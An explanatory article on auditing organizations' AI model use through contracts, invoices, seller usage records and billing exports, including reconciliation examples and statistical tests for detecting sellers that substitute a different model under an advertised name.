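# Auditing which AI models organizations use through billing, procurement and compute records

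## What is an audit of AI use based on records?

An audit of AI use based on records checks an organization's statements about the AI models it uses against the records created by buying and running those models. These records include contracts, invoices, sellers' counts of usage and data-center logs. The method has no standard name. Its parts come from financial auditing, the oversight of public purchasing, research on AI sold as a service, and compute governance, which studies how states could regulate AI through the computing power it needs.

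Without such records, outsiders depend on self-reports, such as survey answers, certifications, or entries in an AI inventory, the list that some public bodies publish of their own AI systems. An organization may misstate its use on purpose, or it may not know what it uses, since staff and suppliers can bring in a model without telling the person who fills in the form. Examining the output seldom shows whether an organization used a model, because a watermark (a hidden signal marking text or images as a model's work) is present only if someone added it. A purchase, however, normally leaves an entry in at least two sets of books.

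### Routes to a model

An organization can access the same model in several ways, and the route determines whose records show the use. The simplest route is a direct API, an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The seller usually charges by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word, so it has to count tokens. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count the tokens in each request and link requests to an authenticated account.

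| Route | Who sends the invoice | What the user holds | What others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The model's developer | Contract, invoices, access keys in its software | Usage records and request logs at the developer |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | A line in the cloud bill | Usage records at the cloud company, a sale in the developer's accounts |
| Other reseller | The reseller | An invoice, perhaps without the model's name | The reseller's records of its customers, the developer's records of the reseller |
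| AI built into other software | The software vendor | A license or subscription | The vendor's usage data, the developer's records of the vendor |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody, for the model itself | Model files, hardware purchases or a hosting agreement | Data-center records, if the machines are rented |

Companies can buy Anthropic's Claude models through cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's summary for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn of an Anthropic share prospectus obtained by Reuters, reports that sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds were about $2.16 billion in 2025. They made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue that year, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of which was to be collected through Amazon and Google, in some cases from customers who had contracts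 with Anthropic itself. An auditor following one customer's use of Claude may therefore find that the customer has a contract with Anthropic but pays Amazon or Google.

The amounts in the customer's and the provider's records may also differ. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud partners and books the partners' cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Anthropic's partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. At that rate, a customer's $100 payment would appear as $100 of revenue under Anthropic's convention and $84 under OpenAI's. Auditors use the term reconciliation for comparing separate records of the same activity and explaining the differences. In this example, reconciliation would find a $16 difference caused by the accounting convention, even though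 nobody had hidden anything.

When AI is built into other software, the customer's records may not mention the model at all. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Microsoft has added Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. A company that subscribes to Copilot has bought a Microsoft product, so its accounts department could report in good faith that it has never paid for Claude. Ansari distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to others and the user who sends the queries. A seller's records normally name only the next party in that chain.

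Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so there is no sale of the model to record, and the remaining evidence concerns the machines. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalog for criminal investigators of the traces that AI systems leave, lists hosting agreements and payments for rented servers, as well as contracts and usage logs for hardware rented for training. If the organization owns the machines, these rental records don't exist either, and Ansari treats such local use as a limit on what monitoring through commercial providers can cover.

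### Four claims an audit can test

The simplest claim is that an organization uses a named model. One trustworthy record of a transaction with that model in the right period is enough to support it. Showing that the organization does not use the model is much harder, because the auditor needs grounds for thinking that no record exists on any of the routes above. Financial auditors recognize the same asymmetry. *AS 1105*, the rule on evidence from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of listed companies, separates the assertion that recorded transactions occurred from the assertion that the accounts include every transaction they should.

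A third kind of claim is about quantity, and it means little without a unit and a period. Fortune reported an Associated Press finding that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200 times after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. To check a figure like that, an auditor has to know which months it covers and whether it counts tokens, requests, dollars or accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

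An audit can also examine the purpose of AI use. The same Fortune article covers Microsoft's statement that it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI technologies were used to target or harm people in Gaza. This is about the hardest kind of statement to audit because it is both negative and about purpose.

### What each record proves

Suppose a city housing office says that it uses a model called Alder, and only to translate letters to tenants. Its contract with the seller covers Alder and a second model, Birch, up to $200,000 a year. The contract proves permission to use either model, but not that anyone at the office has used one. The March invoice is for $1,800 of "AI services". Together with a matching bank entry, it proves payment, but a customer can pay in advance for capacity that it never uses. The seller's usage record for March shows 300 million tokens, all on Birch. This proves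 consumption and contradicts the office's statement about which model it uses. Only the request log, which records individual calls, shows that staff had been pasting in housing applications and asking for a score out of ten.

The four documents are ordered by how strong they are as evidence of use, and the stronger ones are generally less available. Businesses tend to keep contracts and invoices for years, whereas OpenAI, according to Ansari, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. A log without content holds little more than times, sizes and account names, so an auditor can guess what the model was used for but seldom prove it.

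Microsoft faced this difficulty in 2025. In August, The Guardian reported, citing several sources, that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) responded that its terms of service prohibit such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations. The reviewers did not open the customer's files. They used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, as the company's president explained to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). They found evidence that Israel's defense ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

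The evidence for the four claims is uneven. The records confirmed use. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change the factual findings, but it gives no quantities and refers only to "Azure AI services, including language translation", without naming a model. About the purpose of that use, Smith conceded that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) makes the harsher point that nobody has explained exactly what the military stored or how it used the material in operations.

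The Decoder also reports that leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers, and that it remained unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit in question. Metered data often has this weakness because usage is recorded by account, and several offices may share one. Still, evidence of consumption, together with the press reports, was enough for Microsoft to act against a government customer.

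### Who keeps the record

An organization's own ledgers, purchase orders and logs are first-party records. Third-party records are kept by others, such as a seller, a bank or a cloud provider. Auditors have long preferred third-party records. Under the PCAOB's standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly. Under the same standard, questioning a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. The same reasoning applies to AI use, because a buyer that wants to conceal its use of a model can relabel an expense in its own ledger but would need the seller's help to change the seller's usage record.

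However, a record-keeper outside the audited organization is not necessarily neutral. GAO's *Requirements*, the US Government Accountability Office's evidence rules for auditors of public programs, prefer evidence from a third party who is knowledgeable, credible and unbiased over evidence from management "or others who have a direct interest in the audited entity". A seller of AI has an interest in keeping its customers. In the Azure case, Microsoft was examining both a client and its own conduct as a supplier. Amazon and Google would have conflicts of interest in giving evidence about Anthropic, since they invest in it, supply its computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

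Some records come from a third party but are held by the buyer being audited. The buyer may hand the auditor a PDF of the seller's invoice, or a spreadsheet downloaded from the seller's website. Ansari notes that Google writes its logs of requests to other developers' models on its cloud into a database table that the customer owns. The PCAOB has added a paragraph to its standard for this situation. The auditor should find out where the company got the electronic information and how it received, stored and processed it, and then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent a change. PCAOB (2025) applies the requirement to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor can also write to the seller for confirmation, so that the evidence doesn't pass through the buyer, if the seller is willing and free to answer.

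More independent evidence can be less useful. According to PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021), the more relevant information may come from the less reliable source. This will usually be the case for AI use. A bank's record of a payment to a cloud company is hard to fake but contains almost no information about the model. The buyer's own log of prompts could show what the model was used for, though the buyer has full control over that log. A careful auditor would want both records and would check whether their dates and amounts match. The PCAOB and the GAO wrote their rules for company accounts and public programs, so the rules apply to AI models by analogy.

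### Origins of the idea

The proposal to use sellers' logs for oversight predates current chatbots. When Javadi, Cloete and colleagues wrote *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), the typical product was face recognition or translation by API. They compared how Amazon, Microsoft and Google priced their image-analysis services and found that all three charged broadly in line with use, by the image or by the service requested. Sellers must record transactions to bill this way, so part of the system needed to monitor customers already existed.

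Javadi and colleagues sketched a system that an AI provider could use to check whether customers are breaking the rules of its service. One component would gather the request, the response and metadata for each transaction, such as the time, network address and size of the input. Another would compare these data with warning signs. A very high rate of face-detection requests, for example, might mean that a customer was watching a whole population, and a sudden change from a customer's normal pattern might also deserve a look. Javadi and colleagues stressed that such signs are only indications. They also saw why a provider might rather "play dumb", since knowledge of illegal use could create a duty to stop it. Using the same data to test a customer's public statements is an extension of their idea.

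The 2026 catalog by Staeves and colleagues approaches the subject from the perspective of criminal investigation. It sorts the traces of an AI system into seven stages, from governance to use, and lists the usage and billing records that providers typically retain among the traces of use. The researchers note that these records may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot reach the model itself. They advise starting with ordinary documents and treating the model as a last resort, because no reliable method yet exists for analyzing it. They add that who holds a trace determines which country's law and which legal procedure apply, and therefore whether investigators can obtain it.

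The remark about billing logs is sensible but has had little testing. The catalog's table matching traces to investigative questions does not assign billing logs to any question. Its trial case, the official investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, yielded 30 AI-related traces, none of which was a bill. The Azure review comes closer to a test. The seller had ruled out reading the customer's content, but its own business records were enough to establish that the ministry had used AI services, though the published findings do not identify a model.

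## What do bills and usage records say about the model?

Microsoft's findings on the Israeli defense ministry referred only to AI services, but Azure's ordinary billing data is often more specific. According to Microsoft's guide to managing AI costs, Azure charges for language models through meters, and a customer who groups the bill by meter can see what each model's input and output cost. Other sellers itemize charges differently. Some products come with hardly any breakdown, and an auditor who has only the total can say very little about the model.

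### One total, many possible models

Sellers usually charge one price for input tokens, which make up the customer's request, and a higher price for output tokens, which the model generates. If nothing else affects the price, then:

bill = sum over models of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The total on a bill doesn't show which model an organization used. The housing office, for example, says it uses Alder. Suppose Alder costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, Birch costs $3 and $15, and the office's April invoice is for $1,200. That total fits 200 million input and 40 million output tokens on Birch, at $600 for each part. It also fits 600 million input and 120 million output tokens on Alder, or a mixture with half the money going to each model. To tell these apart, the auditor would need the input and output token counts for each model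 on the price list.

A token count helps an auditor narrow down which model was used, even if the record doesn't name it. In March the office paid $1,800 for 300 million tokens, or $6 per million on average. Alder costs at most $5 per million tokens, so the office cannot have used Alder alone. April's average of $4 per million might be less helpful, because it could come from Birch with mostly input tokens or from Alder with mostly output tokens. The auditor would then need separate counts of input and output tokens.

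Real price lists make it less reliable to infer the model from the amount billed. The cost-management company Finout lists two OpenAI models on Azure, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same basic price. They differ only in the price of cached input, which is text the seller has stored from an earlier request. An auditor can therefore tell them apart by the amounts billed only if the customer uses caching. A model's price can also change. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* page lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 per million tokens until August 31, 2026, and $3 and $15 after that.

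If a usage record lists each model separately, the auditor doesn't have to infer which model was used. For example, if April's record shows 200 million input and 40 million output tokens on Birch, the auditor needs the prices only to check that this usage accounts for the $1,200 charge. However, the seller supplies the model name on the record, and it could be false.

### What the sellers' records name

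OpenAI reports usage and cost separately, and the cost report, which best matches what the customer paid, has no model field. According to OpenAI's *Usage*, the reference for both reports, a customer can total its tokens by project, user, access key or model, but the model's name appears only when the query groups results by model. An export grouped by project alone would show tokens without a model, although OpenAI has the name. The cost report gives amounts by line item, project or key, so any model name has to be in the wording of the line item. OpenAI warns that the two reports may not match perfectly and recommends the cost report for financial purposes because it agrees with the invoice.

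OpenAI's usage page used to group much of the billing under "other models", according to a customer in *Introducing the Usage API*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The customer was glad to see models listed by name again.

Anthropic's cost report can identify the exact version of a model. A sample line in Anthropic's reference carries the label "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", whose last eight digits are the version's date. Auditors could misread the amount on that line as dollars, because it is listed as "123.78912" and the currency as US dollars. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* explains that the report states amounts in cents, so the charge is about $1.24.

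An auditor needs both Anthropic's cost report and its usage report, because each omits something the other includes. The cost report leaves out charges for Priority Tier, a way of buying capacity in advance, but the usage report includes the tokens. Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers appears only in the cost report, as a charge. Only a member of the customer's organization with the administrator role can create the key that opens either report, so an outside auditor depends on that person or on Anthropic.

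Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from many developers through Bedrock. The billing code for a charge can contain the model's name. AWS's *Understanding your Amazon Bedrock Cost and Usage Report data* gives the example "USE1-Claude4.6Sonnet-input-tokens", which shows the region, the numbered release and the type of token, but not a dated version.

Billing codes do not consistently name the model. In July 2026, an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod called Claude Sonnet 5 through Bedrock, told it to answer only "ok", and then looked up the charge. Classmethod's *I tried checking IAM principal-based cost allocation (Amazon Bedrock) from CUR 2.0* (2026) shows one line with 11 output tokens and a cost of $0.00011, or $10 per million tokens, the promotional price. The billing code on this line gave the region and token type but not the model, and the description began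 "AWS Marketplace software usage". The model's name appeared in the resource ID, a field the engineer had switched on when setting up the export. By contrast, Classmethod's *Checking the Billing Classification of Grok 4.6 on Bedrock in Cost Explorer* found codes that included the names Grok 4.6 and Gemma 4 31b.

This should matter less in newer records. AWS (2026) announced on July 20 that the current format of its billing export would include the model's developer and name in standard fields by default. Customers on the older format do not get these fields.

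On Azure, a meter's name may include the model version. Dilallo, who described his company's reporting in a guest post for Microsoft, had a meter called "gpt 4o 0513 Input global Tokens", where 0513 means the May 13 version. Azure's list of services includes Azure OpenAI under "Cognitive Services", not under its own name. Microsoft also bills some models from other developers through its marketplace. Those charges appear under the resource group, a wider container, so an auditor who opened only the AI resource would miss them.

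GitHub, the code-hosting company that sells the Copilot programming assistant, offers three billing reports. According to GitHub's *Billing reports reference*, only the AI usage report has a model field, with "claude-sonnet-4" as the example. That report breaks tokens down by day, model and user. The summarized report can cover a whole year and gives the product and the SKU (a seller's code for one priced item), but not the model.

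### A common billing format

The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is an attempt to put all sellers' charges into the same columns. FinOps is the management of cloud and other technology spending. APMdigest reported that Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle contributed to version 1.0. The shared format would let an auditor search bills from several clouds for AI charges at once, because it has a service category called "AI and Machine Learning".

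The FOCUS billing format has no column for the model. The FinOps Foundation, the industry body behind FOCUS, puts the model and its price into the SKU columns and a publisher-name column in its guidance on AI charges. The auditor then has to look up the SKU in the seller's price list, which works only if the seller gives each model its own code. Version 1.4 removed the publisher column (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026, *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*). Its replacements identify the service's seller, its host and the invoice issuer. They are useful for tracing resellers, as the FinOps Foundation noted when it introduced the first two, but none of these companies has to be the one that made the model. Version 1.5 is to break down AI spending by token type and workload, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

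The records compare as follows.

| Record | What can identify the model | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage report | Model field, if the query groups by model | Named model |
| OpenAI cost report | Wording of the line item | Depends on the wording |
| Anthropic cost report | `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` | Dated version |
| Azure meter | `gpt 4o 0513 Input global Tokens` | Dated version |
| Bedrock billing code | `USE1-Claude4.6Sonnet-input-tokens` | Numbered release |
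| GitHub AI usage report | `claude-sonnet-4` | Numbered release |
| GitHub summarized report | Product and SKU | Product |
| FOCUS file | SKU, looked up in a price list | Depends on the seller |

### How far back the records go

Sellers' documentation is clearer about how much one report can cover than about how long the seller keeps the data. Anthropic returns at most 31 daily totals per request, so a full-year audit takes twelve requests, and its guide gives no retention period. GitHub's AI usage report is also limited to 31 days, which has a larger effect because the report that covers a year doesn't include the model. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, lets a customer query 90 days of costs by model, but nothing from before August 5, 2026.

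AWS and Azure customers can export billing data to their own storage, where they may keep it for years. But a fresh export from the seller is better evidence for any period the seller still covers.

### Reconciling the records

Reconciliation starts with the contract, which lists the prices, the discounts and the company that will send the bill. The auditor checks that the invoice matches the contract on period, account and currency. The auditor then multiplies each quantity in the usage record by the contract price for that model and type of token, and checks whether the sum matches the invoice. Finally, the auditor adds up the customer's own request log by model and day and compares these totals with the seller's.

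An auditor usually has to work with totals, because bills do not list individual requests. AWS's guide to its billing data first says that the data includes line-item detail for every request, but later explains that the bill combines requests by hour or by day and carries no request identifier. The guide recommends matching the request log to the bill by model and billing code. Bedrock customers have to switch this log on, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026), so a missing log is weak evidence of concealment.

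Bills and usage records seldom agree at first. Suppose the housing office logs 196 million input tokens and 39 million output tokens on Birch in May, which would cost $1,173 at list price, but receives an invoice for $500. All prices here are invented.

| Item | Input tokens | Output tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office's request log, at list price | 196 million | 39 million | $1,173.00 |
| Repeated calls that the office logged once | +2 million | +0.5 million | +$13.50 |
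| Calls on the other side of midnight, net | +2 million | +0.5 million | +$13.50 |
| Seller's usage record, at list price | 200 million | 40 million | $1,200.00 |
| Caching | | | −$262.50 |
| Contract discount of 20% | | | −$187.50 |
| Prepaid credit | | | −$250.00 |
| Amount due | | | $500.00 |

The repeated calls come from software that resends a request when the first attempt times out. The seller may or may not charge for both. Microsoft tells customers that the charge for a failed request depends on whether it involved billable processing, so an error code alone doesn't show whether they were charged. If failed requests are charged, a log that keeps only successful answers will show less usage than the bill.

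Because of time zones, a buyer's log and a seller's record can put the same usage in different months. GitHub, for example, dates all usage by UTC, the world's reference time. When an office in California runs a job on the evening of April 30, it is already May 1 in UTC, so the office's log counts the job in April and the seller's record counts it in May. Jobs run on the evening of May 31 likewise move out of May and into June in the seller's record. The table shows the net effect for May.

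Caching is the largest item here, and AWS calls it the most common reason Bedrock bills don't match usage. When a customer sends the same long instructions many times, the seller can store them, charging more than the ordinary input price to store them and less to read them back. In the example, 100 million of the 200 million input tokens were cache reads at $0.30 per million, 10 million were cache writes at $3.75, and the other 90 million were charged at the usual $3. The input therefore cost $337.50 instead of $600.

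Sellers also count cached tokens differently. OpenAI's total for input tokens already includes them, so an auditor who added them to that total would count them twice. AWS lists ordinary input, cache reads and cache writes on separate lines, so an auditor who left out the cache lines would count too few tokens.

Discounts and credits lower the payment without changing the use. GitHub's reports list usage included in the customer's plan at its full amount, then subtract it as a discount. A team could use a model heavily and owe nothing, so the auditor should look at the gross amount. Taxes raise the payment, and FOCUS usage data typically excludes them. Alpay and Cowsert describe a new invoice dataset in FOCUS 1.4 that includes taxes and links invoice lines to usage through shared identifiers.

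Some differences between bills and usage records disappear if the auditor waits. OpenAI typically invoices enterprise customers within two weeks after the month ends, according to its *API billing and invoice timing*. Microsoft advises customers to allow for delayed data before assuming a billing error. It also advises them to use the invoice instead of the estimates in its AI portal, which don't reflect negotiated prices.

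If the records still differ after all this, where they differ can help explain why. Suppose the seller's record contains ten million tokens on Alder and the office's log contains none. Caching and time zones cannot explain a whole missing model, so somebody is probably using the account outside the software that writes the log. The reason may be innocent. For instance, staff can try out Claude in Anthropic's browser-based Workbench, and this usage appears in Anthropic's report without an access key.

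Even a successful reconciliation covers only the accounts that the auditor knows about. The FinOps Foundation notes that organizations buy AI through marketplaces, direct purchases and new items in existing enterprise agreements. The housing office's books could balance to the cent while a colleague paid for another model on a separate account.

### Which office used the model

Records that identify the model clearly may not show clearly who used it. In Classmethod's test, the Bedrock bill identified all four kinds of caller that the engineer tried, including an individual user and a virtual machine. Such detail would help in a case like the Israeli one, where several units may have shared an account. But many organizations send all their requests through a gateway, a single program that sits between staff and the model. According to AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*, the bill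 then records the gateway as the caller, unless the customer has set up the gateway to pass on each user's identity.

Direct purchases from model developers have a similar weakness. Members of a FinOps Foundation working group named them as the hardest kind of AI spending to manage, partly because programmers buy access themselves and the bills lack business context. Anthropic can supply a dated model version for these purchases, so an auditor may learn exactly which model an organization used but still have to ask the organization what it was for.

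### Where the model's name disappears

The bill for a flat subscription doesn't depend on use. Microsoft 365 Copilot costs a fixed amount per seat, as the FinOps blog PromptKing points out, so the invoice grows with the number of licensed employees, regardless of how much they use it. Because Microsoft has added Claude to the product, the same invoice line can cover work by models from more than one developer. AWS has a billing category for flat subscription fees, and its *Lineitem columns* gives the coding tool Kiro Enterprise as an example.

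Vendors can also bundle an AI feature into office software at no extra charge, in which case the customer's contract and invoice may look the same as the year before. The auditor would have to read the vendor's product announcements to learn that the software included a model, and would still not know whether anyone had used it.

With prepaid credits, which OpenAI offers to individual and team customers, the customer pays before choosing a model, so the receipt can't show which model was used. Some vendors also convert tokens into their own billing units. GitHub charges for Copilot use in "AI credits", at a different rate for each model, according to PromptKing. A total in credits, like a total in dollars, doesn't identify the model, because a few requests to an expensive model can use as many credits as many requests to a cheap one.

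The rules on what a credit can buy occasionally help an auditor narrow down which model was used. Azure customers can spend prepaid credit on models that Microsoft sells itself, but not on other developers' models billed through the marketplace. If the records show that prepaid credit covered an AI charge, the auditor can rule out the marketplace models for that charge.

Automatic routing makes the model's name vary from one request to the next. Microsoft sells a "model router" that reads each request and passes it to the model that seems most suitable. Its product page, *model-router*, lists models from several developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. A customer could truthfully say that it has deployed one model, the router, while its requests go to many. heise online's *New AI models in the Amazon cloud* describes routing that AWS introduced for Bedrock, which chooses within a single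 model family, so only the exact model can be uncertain.

Every response from Microsoft's router includes the name of the model that answered, but Microsoft leaves it to the customer to log that field. A customer that does not log it has no record of its own showing which model handled which request. The customer can also restrict the router to a list of approved models. An auditor could use that list, and the dates of any changes to it, to establish which models could have handled requests.

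The list may change without any action by the customer. Microsoft replaces retired models behind the router, and if automatic updates are on, the customer's code and the address it calls stay the same. A statement about which models are in use could be accurate in January and wrong by June, and no new contract or software change would alert the person who made it.

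## Is the model named on the bill the one that ran?

A usage record shows the seller's label for the model, which is often copied from the customer's request. For example, a customer's software may request a model called Birch. The seller's system assigns the request to a machine, counts the tokens and records them under Birch. If the machine was running another model, Alder, the usage record still shows Birch and the invoice still charges Birch's price, so the two documents match. Reconciling them can show that the seller's books are consistent, but not which model ran.

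Researchers call it model substitution when a seller serves a different model, or an altered version, under the name the customer ordered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons a seller might do this. Large models are expensive to run, so a seller can increase its profit by quietly using a cheaper one. A seller may also send requests to another model to keep the service going when the machines running the named model are overloaded.

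### Four ways the name can mislead

In an outright substitution, the seller runs a different model. It might charge for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but run the 70-billion-parameter version.

A seller can also run an altered version of the right model. Usually the seller has quantized it, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits (for example, 8 or 4 instead of 16) to save memory. The seller may sincerely think the name still applies. Software bugs can also change what the customer gets. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies selling Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Some sellers' versions were only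 61–72% similar to a reference version on a coarse measure of how the model used external tools.

A reseller can bill a customer for an expensive model but run a cheaper one. The developer named on the bill may then have had no part in the sale.

Finally, a product's name can be accurate without identifying the underlying model. Cursor, a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in 2026 and presented it as its own. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials did not mention that Cursor had built it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account confirmed Cursor's explanation and said the arrangement was an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) includes an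 estimate from Cursor employee Lee Robinson that roughly a quarter of the pretraining, the main phase of training, came from the base model.

A company using Composer 2 at launch could have said in good faith that it used no Chinese model, and its bills would have supported the statement. Comparing the service with a genuine copy of Composer 2 would not have exposed the error, because Cursor was serving the genuine model. The evidence was in the dealings between Cursor, Fireworks and Moonshot. An auditor also has to check each version separately, because the answer can change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Cursor's maker told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

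### Comparing samples with a reference model

An auditor who suspects a substitution can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the named model, and compare the answers. Individual answers prove little, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that, for every prompt x in the test, the reference model P and the service Q give each possible answer y with the same probability:

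P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The test statistic is a distance between the two sets of answers, called the maximum mean discrepancy. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Then:

distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

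Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 20 of 50 positions, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 15. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If both sets came from the same model, a reference answer and a service answer would also agree at about 20 positions on average, and the distance would be about zero.

To judge whether a distance of 10 is large, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance of at least 10. An auditor who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5% will wrongly accuse about one honest seller in twenty. The test's power is the share of real substitutions that it detects.

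Gao and colleagues first tried the method on five models they had quantized or watermarked. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Even when comparing characters instead of tokens, which is harder, the test detected every such swap in the simulations except those between some Llama models, where power was about 75%.

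They then bought answers from nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 services, and each test cost a dollar or less. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. The test can't show whether the others had compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

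Cai and colleagues found that a seller can defeat the test simply by using a substitute model for a minority of requests. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest seller. For smaller models, the test had little power even when every answer came from an 8-bit version.

The choice of reference also limits the test. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model as a reference, but the only reference for a closed model is normally the developer's own service. An outsider can therefore compare a Claude reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's service, but can check Anthropic's service only against its own earlier answers.

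### Fingerprint questions

Asking a model for its name is easy but unreliable. Models often identify their family and developer correctly, but Cai and colleagues found that they answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A seller can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give a different name. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the models usually identified themselves as Llama, although some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

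Standard exams have similar problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%. Since exam questions are public, a seller could also recognize them and send only those to the model named on the bill.

Better fingerprint questions rely on tendencies that don't come from a model's instructions. When asked for a random number, for example, each model picks some numbers more often than others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote five such questions, each with a short list of letters, numbers or colors to choose from. They asked a trusted service each question 1,000 times to measure how often it gave each answer, and asked the suspect service each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two services' answer frequencies and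 produces a p-value.

The five p-values then have to become one. An ordinary average would hide a single revealing question among four useless ones, so Miao and colleagues use a formula that gives small p-values much more weight:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the questions

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If the p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. The ordinary average of the same p-values is 0.4, which would not suggest one.

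The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each posing as each of the others. For the four models studied in more detail, the decisions were right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus a one-time 6 to 96 cents to record the reference answers.

The same data can help estimate how often a seller substitutes another model. Suppose Birch picks 7 in 80% of its answers and Alder in 30%. If a service sold as Birch picks 7 in 65%, Alder probably supplied 30% of the answers, because 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. Miao and colleagues make this estimate using all five questions and many possible substitutes. They have tested it only in simulations, and it assumes that the seller substitutes at a constant rate. A seller that recognized the five questions could route them to the real model. The method can also raise false alarms,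 since some correctly named models failed after only a small change in settings.

### What researchers found in shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to resellers it calls shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models through undocumented routes, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer its own. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

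Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the name matched but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. To measure how often the method errs, they set up six services of their own, three that ran the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

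These results are good evidence that many of the services differed from the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models they ran. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only nine billion parameters. Yet its scores on a hard mathematics competition were 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5, which is implausible for such a small model. The nearest match in LLMmap's database may have been a poor one. On another service, LLMmap identified GPT-5-mini as the larger GPT-5, but a service trying to cheat its customers would have little reason to substitute a larger model. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

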